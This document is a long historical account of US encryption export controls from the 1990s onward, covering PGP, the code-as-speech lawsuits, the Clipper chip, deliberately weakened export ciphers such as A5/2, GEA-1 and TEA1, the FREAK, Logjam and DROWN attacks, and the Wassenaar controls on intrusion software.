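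Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, explained why the number of people using encryption mattered so much. An interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. If few people use encryption, an encrypted message stands out and the system records it. If many people do, the system cannot pick out the messages that matter, and its disks fill up. Encrypting even a few percent of the world's messages with 40-bit keys would have seriously hindered interception. The NSA therefore made a real concession in 1992, and it had good reason to stop any kind of encryption from becoming a default setting.

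The council concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of cryptography around the world. Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems, which had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But most foreign products did nothing except encrypt, and people were less likely to use a separate program than a feature of one they already had. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Some foreign products were also badly designed, such as a British program that accepted keys of a single character. Lotus conceded that the controls had succeeded by one important measure, since "no mass-deployed worldwide cryptography has emerged".

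The controls were not the only reason encryption was rare abroad. It was also rare inside the United States, where it was legal at any strength, and the council thought this was partly because few people worried about security. The controls also could not restrain the major powers, which designed their own ciphers. Some of the NSA's foreign targets were already using encryption that was unbreakable in practice.

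The cost was just as hard to measure. The council estimated that the controls affected a market of at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but its high and low estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. Companies also lost information that encryption might have protected. Intruders apparently copied computer files at one multinational's customer support offices in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the leniency usually given to American firms' foreign offices did not easily apply.

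## How the export limits were evaded, challenged and lifted, 1991–2000

Export licences gave the government power over companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad, but much less over people who gave programs away. By 1995 some of those people were suing the government.

### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 a US Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in a way for the government to read messages. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal. He missed five mortgage payments while finishing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program, and then gave it away so it would spread widely.

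PGP encrypts each message with a secret-key cipher, which is fast, and then encrypts that cipher's key with the recipient's public key. PGP's keys were far longer than the export rules allowed.

Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he sent the program to two friends on 5 June 1991. One posted it on Peacenet, an internet service that political activists around the world could use. The other posted it on Usenet and, at Zimmermann's request, marked it "US only". The label was only advice to readers, though Zimmermann thought it controlled where Usenet sent the file. According to The Independent, a friend also sent copies to computer bulletin boards from a laptop, using public payphones.

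Zimmermann expected PGP to lose to Privacy Enhanced Mail, a rival standard that used 56-bit DES and was backed by several large companies. Instead, volunteers in many countries offered to help, and by September 1992 they had adapted PGP to several other kinds of computer and translated it into about ten languages.

US customs agents first called Zimmermann in February 1993, and a grand jury in San Jose began to investigate. He later told the Internet Hall of Fame that he was "quite guilty" because he had worked with foreign programmers on the second version of PGP. In November 1994 customs officers questioned him at an airport near Washington and refused to let him have a lawyer present. IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason.

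The three-year investigation did not take PGP out of circulation, and Zimmermann thought it had made the program more popular. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement he wrote for someone else's lawsuit against the export rules, says that by 1996 human rights groups were using PGP to protect witnesses in Guatemala, Burma and the Balkans.

### Exporting a program as a book

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and a computer translates into instructions it can run. In March 1995 MIT Press published all of PGP's source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Two months earlier, the publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no export licence. When it got no answer, it wrote again to say it would go ahead unless it heard back within ten days. More than a year later the department still had not replied.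 Zimmermann heard informally that the agencies involved could not agree.

The foreword to the book of PGP source code warned that exporting it might be illegal, but international book distributors seemed to ignore the warning, according to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995). Hortmann, a mathematician in Bremen, scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Diffie and Landau suspected that the book helped end the case against Zimmermann, because prosecutors would have had to explain why sending the code over the internet was a crime when mailing it in an envelope was not.

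Activists repeated the exercise with PGP 5.0 in 1997, taking 6,000 pages of code in 12 volumes to Norway, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. About 80 volunteers proofread the scanned text, because scanners make mistakes and a single wrong character can stop a program from working (Antonomasia, *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, 1997). The code appeared on a University of Oslo website in August, about two months after the book came out. This gave foreign users a legal copy of code they could already download. A Dutch site had the code before then, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997), though no one claimed that the Dutch copy had left the United States legally.

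### Three lawsuits and what the courts decided

Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, wanted to make the government defend its distinction between code on paper and code on disk. In early 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several strong ciphers. The department said anyone could export the book. When he then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department classified it as a munition. The US State Department (1995) rejected his appeal. Karn (2000) ridiculed the distinction in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, since foreigners could type in the code from the book.

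Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected all his arguments. The judge opened the ruling, *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), by calling the case a "classic example" of people going to court needlessly. While Karn was appealing, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. In *Karn v. Department of State*, the D.C. Circuit appeals court therefore sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. The Commerce Department also refused to let Karn export the disk. In 2000 the government freed published source code from most controls, and Karn agreed to let the court dismiss his case as moot, having got nearly everything he wanted without a court ruling in his favour.

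Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had designed an encryption method and wanted to publish its source code online. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. In December 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel agreed with him in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996). Just over three weeks earlier, the government had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so she had to consider the new rules separately. She ruled against those too in August 1997.

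A panel of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld Judge Patel's decision in May 1999. On 30 September the court voted to have a larger group of its judges rehear the case. Its order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), also withdrew the panel's opinion, which then no longer counted as precedent. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed the rules again in January 2000 and the case went back to Judge Patel.

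At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer told Judge Patel that officials did not want researchers to email them "every time they change something in an algorithm". He promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. Patel relied on this promise and dismissed the case a year later, without deciding whether the rules in force were constitutional. She told Bernstein that he could return to court if anyone threatened him with enforcement. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of improving its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

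The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to put some encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him in July 1997 that he could export a chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled programs. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code mainly performs functions rather than expressing ideas.

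The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed this ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code. The ACLU celebrated the decision as a victory for programmers (*In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*).

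The judges in Junger's case did not decide whether the export controls were lawful, although popular accounts often say that the courts ended the controls by ruling that code is speech. The judges said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would directly reduce it. They found the evidence so far inconclusive and sent the case back to the district court, which first had to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules after the January 2000 changes. Even Karn overstated the result when he wrote in June 2000 that two appeals courts had ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. One of those rulings had been withdrawn nine months earlier.

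### The Clipper chip

While prosecutors were investigating Zimmermann, other officials were trying to keep strong encryption from interfering with government surveillance. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by promising to buy a large number of the new devices, and AT&T recalled the originals.

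The White House announced the alternative, a computer chip called Clipper, on 16 April 1993. It used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack with an 80-bit key, which has 16.8 million times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. Companies could export products containing the chip. In return, the government would hold every chip's built-in key in escrow.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011) describes how the chips worked. Two chips established a new session key for each call. Before they could communicate, each had to send the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the chip's own built-in key, and a 16-bit checksum that the other chip used to check that the field was genuine. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared.

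Police with a wiretap would record the call and use the family key to read the chip's serial number. They would send that number to two agencies, each of which held one share of the chip's built-in key. Reconstructing that key required both shares, so neither agency could listen in alone. The full key decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call.

The NSA invited Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, to its headquarters and gave him some cards containing a more advanced version of the chip. He asked what would stop someone from using Skipjack without giving the government access. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field, and it rejected the field if even one bit had been changed. But it did not have the sender's built-in key, so it could test only the checksum, not whether the serial number and the encrypted session key were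 real.

A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one in every 65,536 random fields will pass. A user could try random fields on his own chip until it accepted one, which was easy for a computer even in 1993, and then send that field with the call. The other person's chip would accept it too. The police would find a meaningless serial number and be unable to recover the session key, but the call would still have the full protection of an NSA cipher.

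Blaze sent his paper to the NSA, whose staff were "extremely good natured about it". Someone leaked it to the *New York Times*, which ran the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) replied that Clipper still met its basic goal and was the only technology that offered both strong security and lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that private use of Clipper was voluntary. Voluntary use was a bigger problem for wiretaps than Blaze's attack, since a criminal who knew enough to forge an access field could more easily use PGP instead.

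Blaze thought that Clipper would have failed even without him. The AT&T device cost more than $1,000, and Clipper worked only in special hardware, while ordinary software could encrypt data for almost nothing. Buyers had to trust a cipher they could not examine and a government database of keys that would attract spies and thieves. Nearly all the written comments NIST received opposed the plan, but the agency adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it. The Defense Department ordered 750,000 encryption cards of a related design, but the government had little influence on other buyers.

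The government then tried to get companies to build key escrow into software. In 1995 it proposed letting them export software with 64-bit keys, instead of 40-bit ones, if an authorised third party could recover the key. By 1996 the term "key escrow" had such a bad reputation that officials were calling the practice "key recovery".

This made American products harder to sell. In 1998 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The Estonian company Cybernetica advertised "long keys and no backdoors", and a German competitor guaranteed that its keys were not in escrow.

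### Counting the foreign alternatives

American companies argued that customers who could not buy strong encryption from them would buy it elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, began counting foreign encryption products in 1993 and had found 656 by December 1997. Researchers at George Washington University and the firm's successor updated the list in three weeks. The updated list, published in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), had 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

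At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers obtained some of them and judged them about as good, on average, as American ones. The competition to replace DES also showed foreign expertise, since 10 of the 15 proposed ciphers came from abroad. Some American companies had bought foreign cryptography firms and kept the staff abroad so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules.

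The count shows that strong encryption was easy to find, but it doesn't show how many people used it. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, had paid for part of the study. Counts like this depend heavily on what the researchers include. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* describes a 2016 count that found only 546 foreign products, although encryption had become far more common by then.

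Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is better evidence that the controls cost American firms business. Banks wanted to offer accounts online, but the American browsers their customers used were limited to 40-bit keys abroad. Brokat sold the banks software that added 128-bit encryption to those browsers while a customer was logged in. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so the controls cost American companies sales of many other products.

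Brokat's success also shows the limits of foreign competition. People who used its software kept their American browsers, and got strong encryption only because a bank had a reason to pay for it. The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that buyers could not easily tell how strong a product was, and sometimes chose a foreign one because its label mentioned DES, even if it was less secure than claimed.

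### How the government gave way

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study the whole policy. The council's panel of 16 experts included many former officials, and the government's critics expected the panel to support the controls. Thirteen members received security clearances and could hear the NSA's secret evidence, unlike the group that proposed voluntary review in 1981. The panel still concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended making DES easy to export and relaxing the other controls gradually, without abolishing them.

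The administration did not follow this advice at first. When it moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department that November, it moved the State Department's licensing staff too, and it gave the Justice Department a role in the process for the first time. Diffie and Landau thought that the Justice Department's growing role eventually weakened the case for controls. Officials had begun to justify the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals increasingly suited police with a court order rather than intelligence agencies that wanted to search foreign communications in bulk. The agencies saw less benefit to themselves in these proposals and became less vocal in supporting them.

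The administration also tried to get other countries to adopt similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption from its control list only if the keys were 64 bits or shorter. But each member decided for itself how to apply the list, and some had never restricted encryption exports.

The agreement soon lost what support it had in Europe. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial satellite links and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on European companies. Denmark had no controls on encryption and France had strict ones, but both now had a reason to want encryption that the NSA could not break.

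Members of Congress began introducing bills to free encryption exports in 1996. None had enough support to override a presidential veto, but in 1999 one passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September that the administration would change the rules itself.

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export widely sold "retail" products with keys of any length after a single government review, and could start shipping if they heard nothing within 30 days. Anyone who put free source code on the internet only had to tell the government. Companies still needed a licence to sell many non-retail products to foreign governments, and the retail category excluded equipment for protecting large communications networks. Diffie and Landau pointed out that national networks were the NSA's main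 targets, so the agency kept the controls it needed most.

In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to ten other countries, including the United States. The Clinton administration responded a month later by dropping its licence requirement for much the same group of countries.

### Which pressures mattered most

Diffie and Landau considered the internet the most obvious cause of the change. Online shops and banks needed encryption, and their growth made the controls more expensive every year. The military also had a reason to want looser rules. It hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers would not build strong encryption into products they could not export.

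Congress probably determined the timing, since the administration acted when the House was about to vote. It changed the regulations instead of accepting a new law, which let it keep the power to tighten them again. Gore was also running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley companies, which hated the controls.

The lawsuits probably had less influence on the overall change, although the administration feared that the Supreme Court would eventually rule against it. All three concerned source code that the plaintiffs wanted to publish. Most software companies kept their source code secret and wanted to sell finished programs, so a victory for Bernstein would not have allowed Netscape or Microsoft to export theirs. The courts' influence is easier to see in the generous rule for free source code, which removed most of the restrictions the three men had complained about.

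Free software was also becoming hard to control in practice. If an operating system left the United States without encryption but with its source code, foreign programmers could add the encryption themselves. The rules relied on every program having a manufacturer who could apply for a licence, but programs like PGP came from loose groups of volunteers in several countries.

Foreign competition clearly caused the last change, in July 2000, when the administration copied the European Union. Its role in earlier changes is less certain because American companies still dominated most of the market, but examples like Brokat gave Congress a reason to expect competition to grow. As late as 2001, the US Department of Commerce argued that controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

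### Did the controls fail?

If the export controls were meant to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to get it, they had failed by the end of 1991, because PGP was free and people abroad were already using it. By the end of the decade, a foreign government, a drug gang or a careful company could choose from hundreds of other products.

But the NSA had cared mainly about how many people used encryption, and by that measure the controls look more successful. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, wrote that the policy had worked for forty of its fifty years. When they reviewed the policy after the rules changed, encryption still protected only a "minuscule" fraction of the world's communications.

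The export controls don't fully explain why most people didn't encrypt their email. Americans could legally use PGP from the start, and in 2001 Zimmermann wrote that it was still almost the only way anyone encrypted email. Diffie and Landau gave two reasons unrelated to the law. Encryption was hard to build into communication systems, and it was expensive to set up but brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. If export rules had been the main obstacle, encryption should have spread rapidly once the government lifted them.

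But PGP was a separate program, and the main effect of the controls was to keep encryption out of the software that people already used. Even the Commerce Department and the NSA accepted in their 1996 study that the controls might have had this effect. The damage could also outlast the rules. Blaze noted that engineers laid the foundations of the web while cryptographers were fighting over key escrow, and that users had lived with the web's poor security ever since.

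The delay probably helped intelligence agencies more than the police. In 2010 American investigators encountered encryption in six of their 3,194 legal wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence they wanted. According to Blaze, this was because the police can usually find an unencrypted copy of a suspect's messages, or the key, on a computer at one end of the conversation. That works for one suspect at a time, but it doesn't help an agency that wants to search millions of foreign messages as they pass through a cable or a satellite.

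## Weak export ciphers and controls on hacking tools after 2000

After January 2000, American companies could sell strong encryption almost anywhere, but much of the world's software still contained the weak ciphers they had built for export. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could use these ciphers against ordinary websites. Mobile phones and police radios also contained weak ciphers, which European designers had made for export and kept secret. By 2015, governments had also started to restrict exports of software for breaking into computers.

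### How attackers revived the export ciphers

When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s these lists included export-grade ciphers, so that an American server could communicate with a foreign customer's browser. By 2015 modern browsers no longer listed them, but many servers still accepted them.

An attacker who controls part of the network between the two computers can change the browser's list to request only an export cipher. The server then sends a weak key, as it would to a very old browser. If the attacker can also get the browser to accept that key, he can break it and read or alter everything sent afterward.

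Researchers announced the first such attack, FREAK, on 3 March 2015. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA had discovered it. The attack relied on a bug that made browsers accept a 512-bit RSA key they had not requested (CERT Coordination Center, *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)*, 2015). The 1992 agreement with software publishers had allowed public keys of up to 512 bits. Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome all had the bug.

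Splitting a 512-bit number into its two primes took about 7.5 hours on computers rented from Amazon and cost $104, according to SecurityWeek. Other researchers soon cut this to under four hours and $75. That was still too slow to intercept a single visit to a website, but many servers created one export-grade key at startup and kept reusing it, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green. An attacker could therefore break the key once and use it against many visitors. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the NSA and the FBI's tip line.

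*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, another attack from 2015, which targets Diffie-Hellman key agreement. In the earlier example of this method, Alice and Bob both knew the numbers 2 and 19. On the web, the server chooses these two numbers and uses an enormous prime instead of 19. For export-grade connections, the prime could be at most 512 bits long, or about 155 digits.

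The server signed its numbers so that no one could change them in transit, but the signature did not cover the name of the cipher. An attacker could therefore request the export version from the server and pass the weak prime it returned to the browser as part of a normal connection. The flaw was in the protocol, so it affected even browsers without bugs.

Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime, and 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of the same two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Major browsers responded by refusing short primes.

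The third attack, DROWN, became public in March 2016. It used the 40-bit export ciphers in SSLv2, an obsolete protocol from the 1990s. Leaving SSLv2 switched on put newer connections at risk because many servers used the same private RSA key for old and new connections. This had seemed harmless because up-to-date browsers never used SSLv2.

An attacker could record modern connections and send altered copies of their encrypted messages to the server through SSLv2. Only 40 secret bits protected each reply, so the attacker could try every value and learn a little about the original message. With about 40,000 of these probes, the attacker could decrypt roughly one in 900 recorded connections. The computing cost $440 and took less than eight hours. On many servers, a bug in a popular encryption library cut the computing time to under a minute on a single PC.

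Scans from around the time of each announcement showed how many websites were at risk.

| Attack | What export rules had weakened | Share of the top million sites at risk | Share of servers with browser-trusted certificates at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | RSA keys (512 bits) | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | Diffie-Hellman primes (512 bits) | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN | Secret-key ciphers (40 bits) | 25% | 22% |

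Of all servers that offered encrypted web connections, 26.3% were vulnerable to FREAK and 33% to DROWN. Operators fixed many of them quickly. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reported that the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable to FREAK fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. By 2019, only about 1.2% of servers were vulnerable to DROWN.

The export rules were only partly to blame. Operators could have switched off the old ciphers at any time after 2000, and each attack also relied on a second mistake, such as a browser bug or a reused key. DROWN's discoverers had no reason to think anyone had used the attack before they announced it, so the known harm was exposure to attack rather than stolen data.

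Still, the rules had created the weak keys and complicated software by requiring it to support two levels of security. Adrian and colleagues noted that the 512-bit limit was supposed to let only the NSA read messages. After two decades of better algorithms and faster computers, a university team could read them too.

### The phone ciphers A5/2 and GEA-1

Anyone could check which ciphers a website offered, but the designers of mobile phone networks kept their ciphers secret. Outsiders therefore took much longer to discover how weak the export versions of those ciphers were.

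GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, originally encrypted calls with a cipher called A5/1. When operators outside Europe began adopting GSM, they ran into export restrictions. The operators' association asked experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) for a second cipher, A5/2, which they designed between November 1992 and March 1993.

The association's policy allowed A5/1 for members of Europe's postal and telecommunications conference and for full members of COCOM, the group through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Most other operators would get A5/2, and a few countries could have GSM only with encryption permanently disabled.

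ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) states that the experts' mathematical analysis found no weakness that would allow practical eavesdropping. In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the design of both GSM ciphers from a phone, and three researchers immediately broke A5/2. One of them, Ian Goldberg, had broken a message that RSA Data Security encrypted with a 40-bit key two years earlier. Another, David Wagner, estimated that A5/2 was about as strong as DES with a 17-bit key, which would have only 131,072 possible values. He thought ETSI's report now suffered from "a certain credibility gap".

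*Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008) made the attack practical. After a few hours of preparation, an ordinary PC could find the key in less than a second from a tiny fragment of an encrypted call.

They also showed that A5/2 endangered people whose networks never used it. A GSM phone used the same key for every cipher, so an attacker with a fake base station could tell the phone to use A5/2, recover the key, and decrypt a conversation that the real network had protected with a stronger cipher. This worked on any phone that supported A5/2. The operators' 1993 policy had called for future phones to support both ciphers, so Europeans were exposed even though A5/2 was meant for customers outside Europe.

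A5/2 was clearly created because of export rules, since one written requirement was that the export controls of several European countries must permit its use. Six national authorities approved it before its release. But ETSI's report mentions no maximum strength, and the only condition it describes as essential for approval was that A5/2 should have a different structure from A5/1. It is therefore unclear whether anyone asked for a cipher as weak as A5/2 turned out to be.

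The evidence that GEA-1 was deliberately weak is stronger. The same ETSI group designed it in 1998 for GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues got the secret design from an anonymous source. Their 2021 paper, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, found that GEA-1's 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of protection.

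GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, or rows of bits, and combines their output to hide the message. Two of the registers have 31 and 33 bits, so together they should have about 2⁶⁴ possible starting positions. The way GEA-1 fills them allows only 2⁴⁰, or one in every 16.8 million. An attacker can search those positions and handle the third register separately, using a 44.5-gigabyte table prepared in advance.

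To test whether GEA-1's weakness could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random variations of the two registers. None lost nearly as much security as GEA-1 did. ETSI had specified that GEA-1 "should be generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* quotes an ETSI spokesperson, who confirmed to Vice that export rules had limited the cipher's strength. GEA-2 followed about a year later without the same flaw, and Charles Brookson wrote in 2001 that looser export laws had made the improvement possible.

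However, no one has identified the law that set the limit at 40 bits. A 1998 French decree let people use and import ciphers without permission if trying every key took no more than 2⁴⁰ attempts, but that exemption did not cover exports. The decree exempted ordinary mobile phones separately.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers still found it in phones in 2021, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021). They also found a way to break GEA-2, though the attack required much more information about the message. ETSI decided that phones should stop supporting GEA-2 too.

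### The radio cipher TEA1

TETRA is a European radio standard that most of the world's police forces use. In the 1990s ETSI created four secret ciphers for it. European police and emergency services got TEA2, and similar organisations elsewhere could use TEA3 if their suppliers obtained an export licence. TEA1 was for commercial customers, including operators of railways, pipelines and power grids, but some police and military forces outside Europe also used it.

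*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first thorough public study of TETRA's security. The researchers extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and discovered that TEA1, which supposedly had an 80-bit key, reduced it to 32 bits. Source code on the Crypto Museum's website shows that TEA1 feeds the key's ten bytes, one after another, into a register that holds only four. Whatever key the user chooses, the result is one of about 4.3 billion values, and an ordinary laptop could find the right one in less than a minute.

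Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, told Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the cipher would not have been exportable if all 80 bits of its key had counted. He said ETSI would have preferred the strongest possible key, but rejected the researchers' description of the reduction as a backdoor. Murgatroyd joined after the design work, so his account of it is second-hand. He knew that the designers had help from "some government authorities", and said the group in charge of TETRA learned of the shorter key only when it received the finished cipher.

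Radio manufacturers knew about the reduction, but customers generally did not. Murgatroyd suggested that customers could have guessed that the ciphers differed in strength, since there were several. Zetter replied that a manufacturer would offer a power company only the radios the company was allowed to buy, so it might never hear of the stronger ciphers. At least one government outside Europe, that of the United States, knew about the weakness by 2006. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) describes a leaked American diplomatic cable from that year about the sale of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran, which gave the strength of the equipment's encryption as "less than 40-bits".

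The 32-bit key was short even by the standards of the 1990s. Murgatroyd thought that length had probably been enough 25 years earlier, but it allows only 1/256 as many values as the 40-bit keys that Goldberg and others had broken by 1997.

Murgatroyd said that anyone who needed high security should add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from one radio to the other. A report quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* says the same researchers later examined one such encryption product and found that it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. ETSI at first followed governments' advice to keep its replacement ciphers secret too. It eventually decided to publish the TETRA ciphers, as *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes, but only after outsiders had worked them out.

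### The 2013 controls on "intrusion software"

Export controls on encryption restricted a defensive technology. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who had agreed on the 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption in 1998, added tools for attack to their list of export-controlled goods. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), they wanted to control the commercial spyware that governments use to monitor people's phones and computers. They also added equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic.

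The new rules defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, so someone who crossed a border with an infected phone was not breaking the rules.

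This definition also covered the tools of people who protect computers. A penetration tester breaks into a company's network with its permission to find weak points before criminals do. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real. Their programs get past protections and run instructions supplied from outside, just as spyware does, and the definition applied regardless of who was using them or why.

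### Why the American draft failed

Members of the arrangement have to put its list into their own laws. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to do so in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015). Companies would need a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada. The bureau promised to look favourably on exports to American companies' foreign branches in most countries and to commercial partners in allied countries. But it would normally refuse to license products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker, or that included tools for hiding an intruder. It could also demand parts of a product's source code.

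The draft explicitly covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. An American who found a flaw in a foreign company's software might have needed a licence to explain it to that company. Published information was exempt, so it could have been legally easier to publish the flaw, where criminals could read about it, than to report it privately to the company that could fix it. Under the deemed export rule, colleagues in the same US office might also have needed a licence to discuss an exploit if one of them was a foreign national.

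The bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the definition covered far more than its drafters had intended, and that companies would need licences for routine security work. Others said the control on technical knowledge could severely hinder legitimate research. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, also wanted stronger and clearer protection for researchers.

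American officials concluded that they could not fix the problem by editing their own draft, because the wording came from the international agreement. They abandoned the draft and spent 2016 and 2017 renegotiating the agreement.

In December 2017 the members agreed on three changes. They reworded the controls on equipment and software to refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, so that the controls would focus on tools for running malicious operations. They exempted products that only deliver software updates. The most important change for researchers exempted technical information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

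### Checking the buyer and the purpose

The United States adopted the revised controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), and they took effect on 7 March 2022 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*). The rule requires a licence for intrusion tools but exempts most exports under an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Whether a sale qualifies depends mainly on the buyer and on what the seller knows about how the buyer will use the product.

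The exception never covers embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. It generally excludes government buyers in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns, and in some of those, including China and Russia, it excludes private buyers too. But it makes allowances for defenders even where private buyers are generally excluded. For example, a bank or hospital there can still buy many of the tools, and people can receive them to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

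In every country, the exception stops applying if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. An American company can sell a penetration-testing program to a French bank that wants to test its own network, but would need a licence to sell the same program to someone planning to break into another company. On a plain reading, the exception also doesn't cover spyware for the police, even in an allied country, because the owner of a suspect's phone has not agreed to the search.

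The deemed export rule also became less strict. A company must still consider whether a foreign colleague works for a restricted government, but the limits on private buyers do not apply to colleagues.

The 40-bit limit weakened a product for everyone, including banks, hospitals and many Americans. The 2021 rule leaves a penetration-testing program's abilities intact, and officials try to keep it from the wrong buyers. If they change their minds about a buyer or a use, they can change the rule without finding and repairing weak software all over the world. AI developers now check some customers in a similar way before providing their most capable models.

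The rule requires the seller to find out who the customer is and recognise signs of misuse. That is manageable for a company that sells expensive security products directly to other companies, but it would have been impossible for Netscape, which let anyone download its browser. The rule exempts published software, so it does not restrict hacking tools that anyone can download for free.

### Did spyware sales fall or move?

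It is hard to tell whether the controls reduced spyware sales or moved them to other countries. Buyers and sellers keep these deals quiet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had no data on exports in the new categories. To estimate how many licences companies would need, the bureau started with the value of all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services in 2019, which was $55.7 billion. It then multiplied this by 12.1%, the share of all American exports that need a licence. This calculation doesn't separate out spyware, so it gives no baseline for measuring a later fall in spyware sales.

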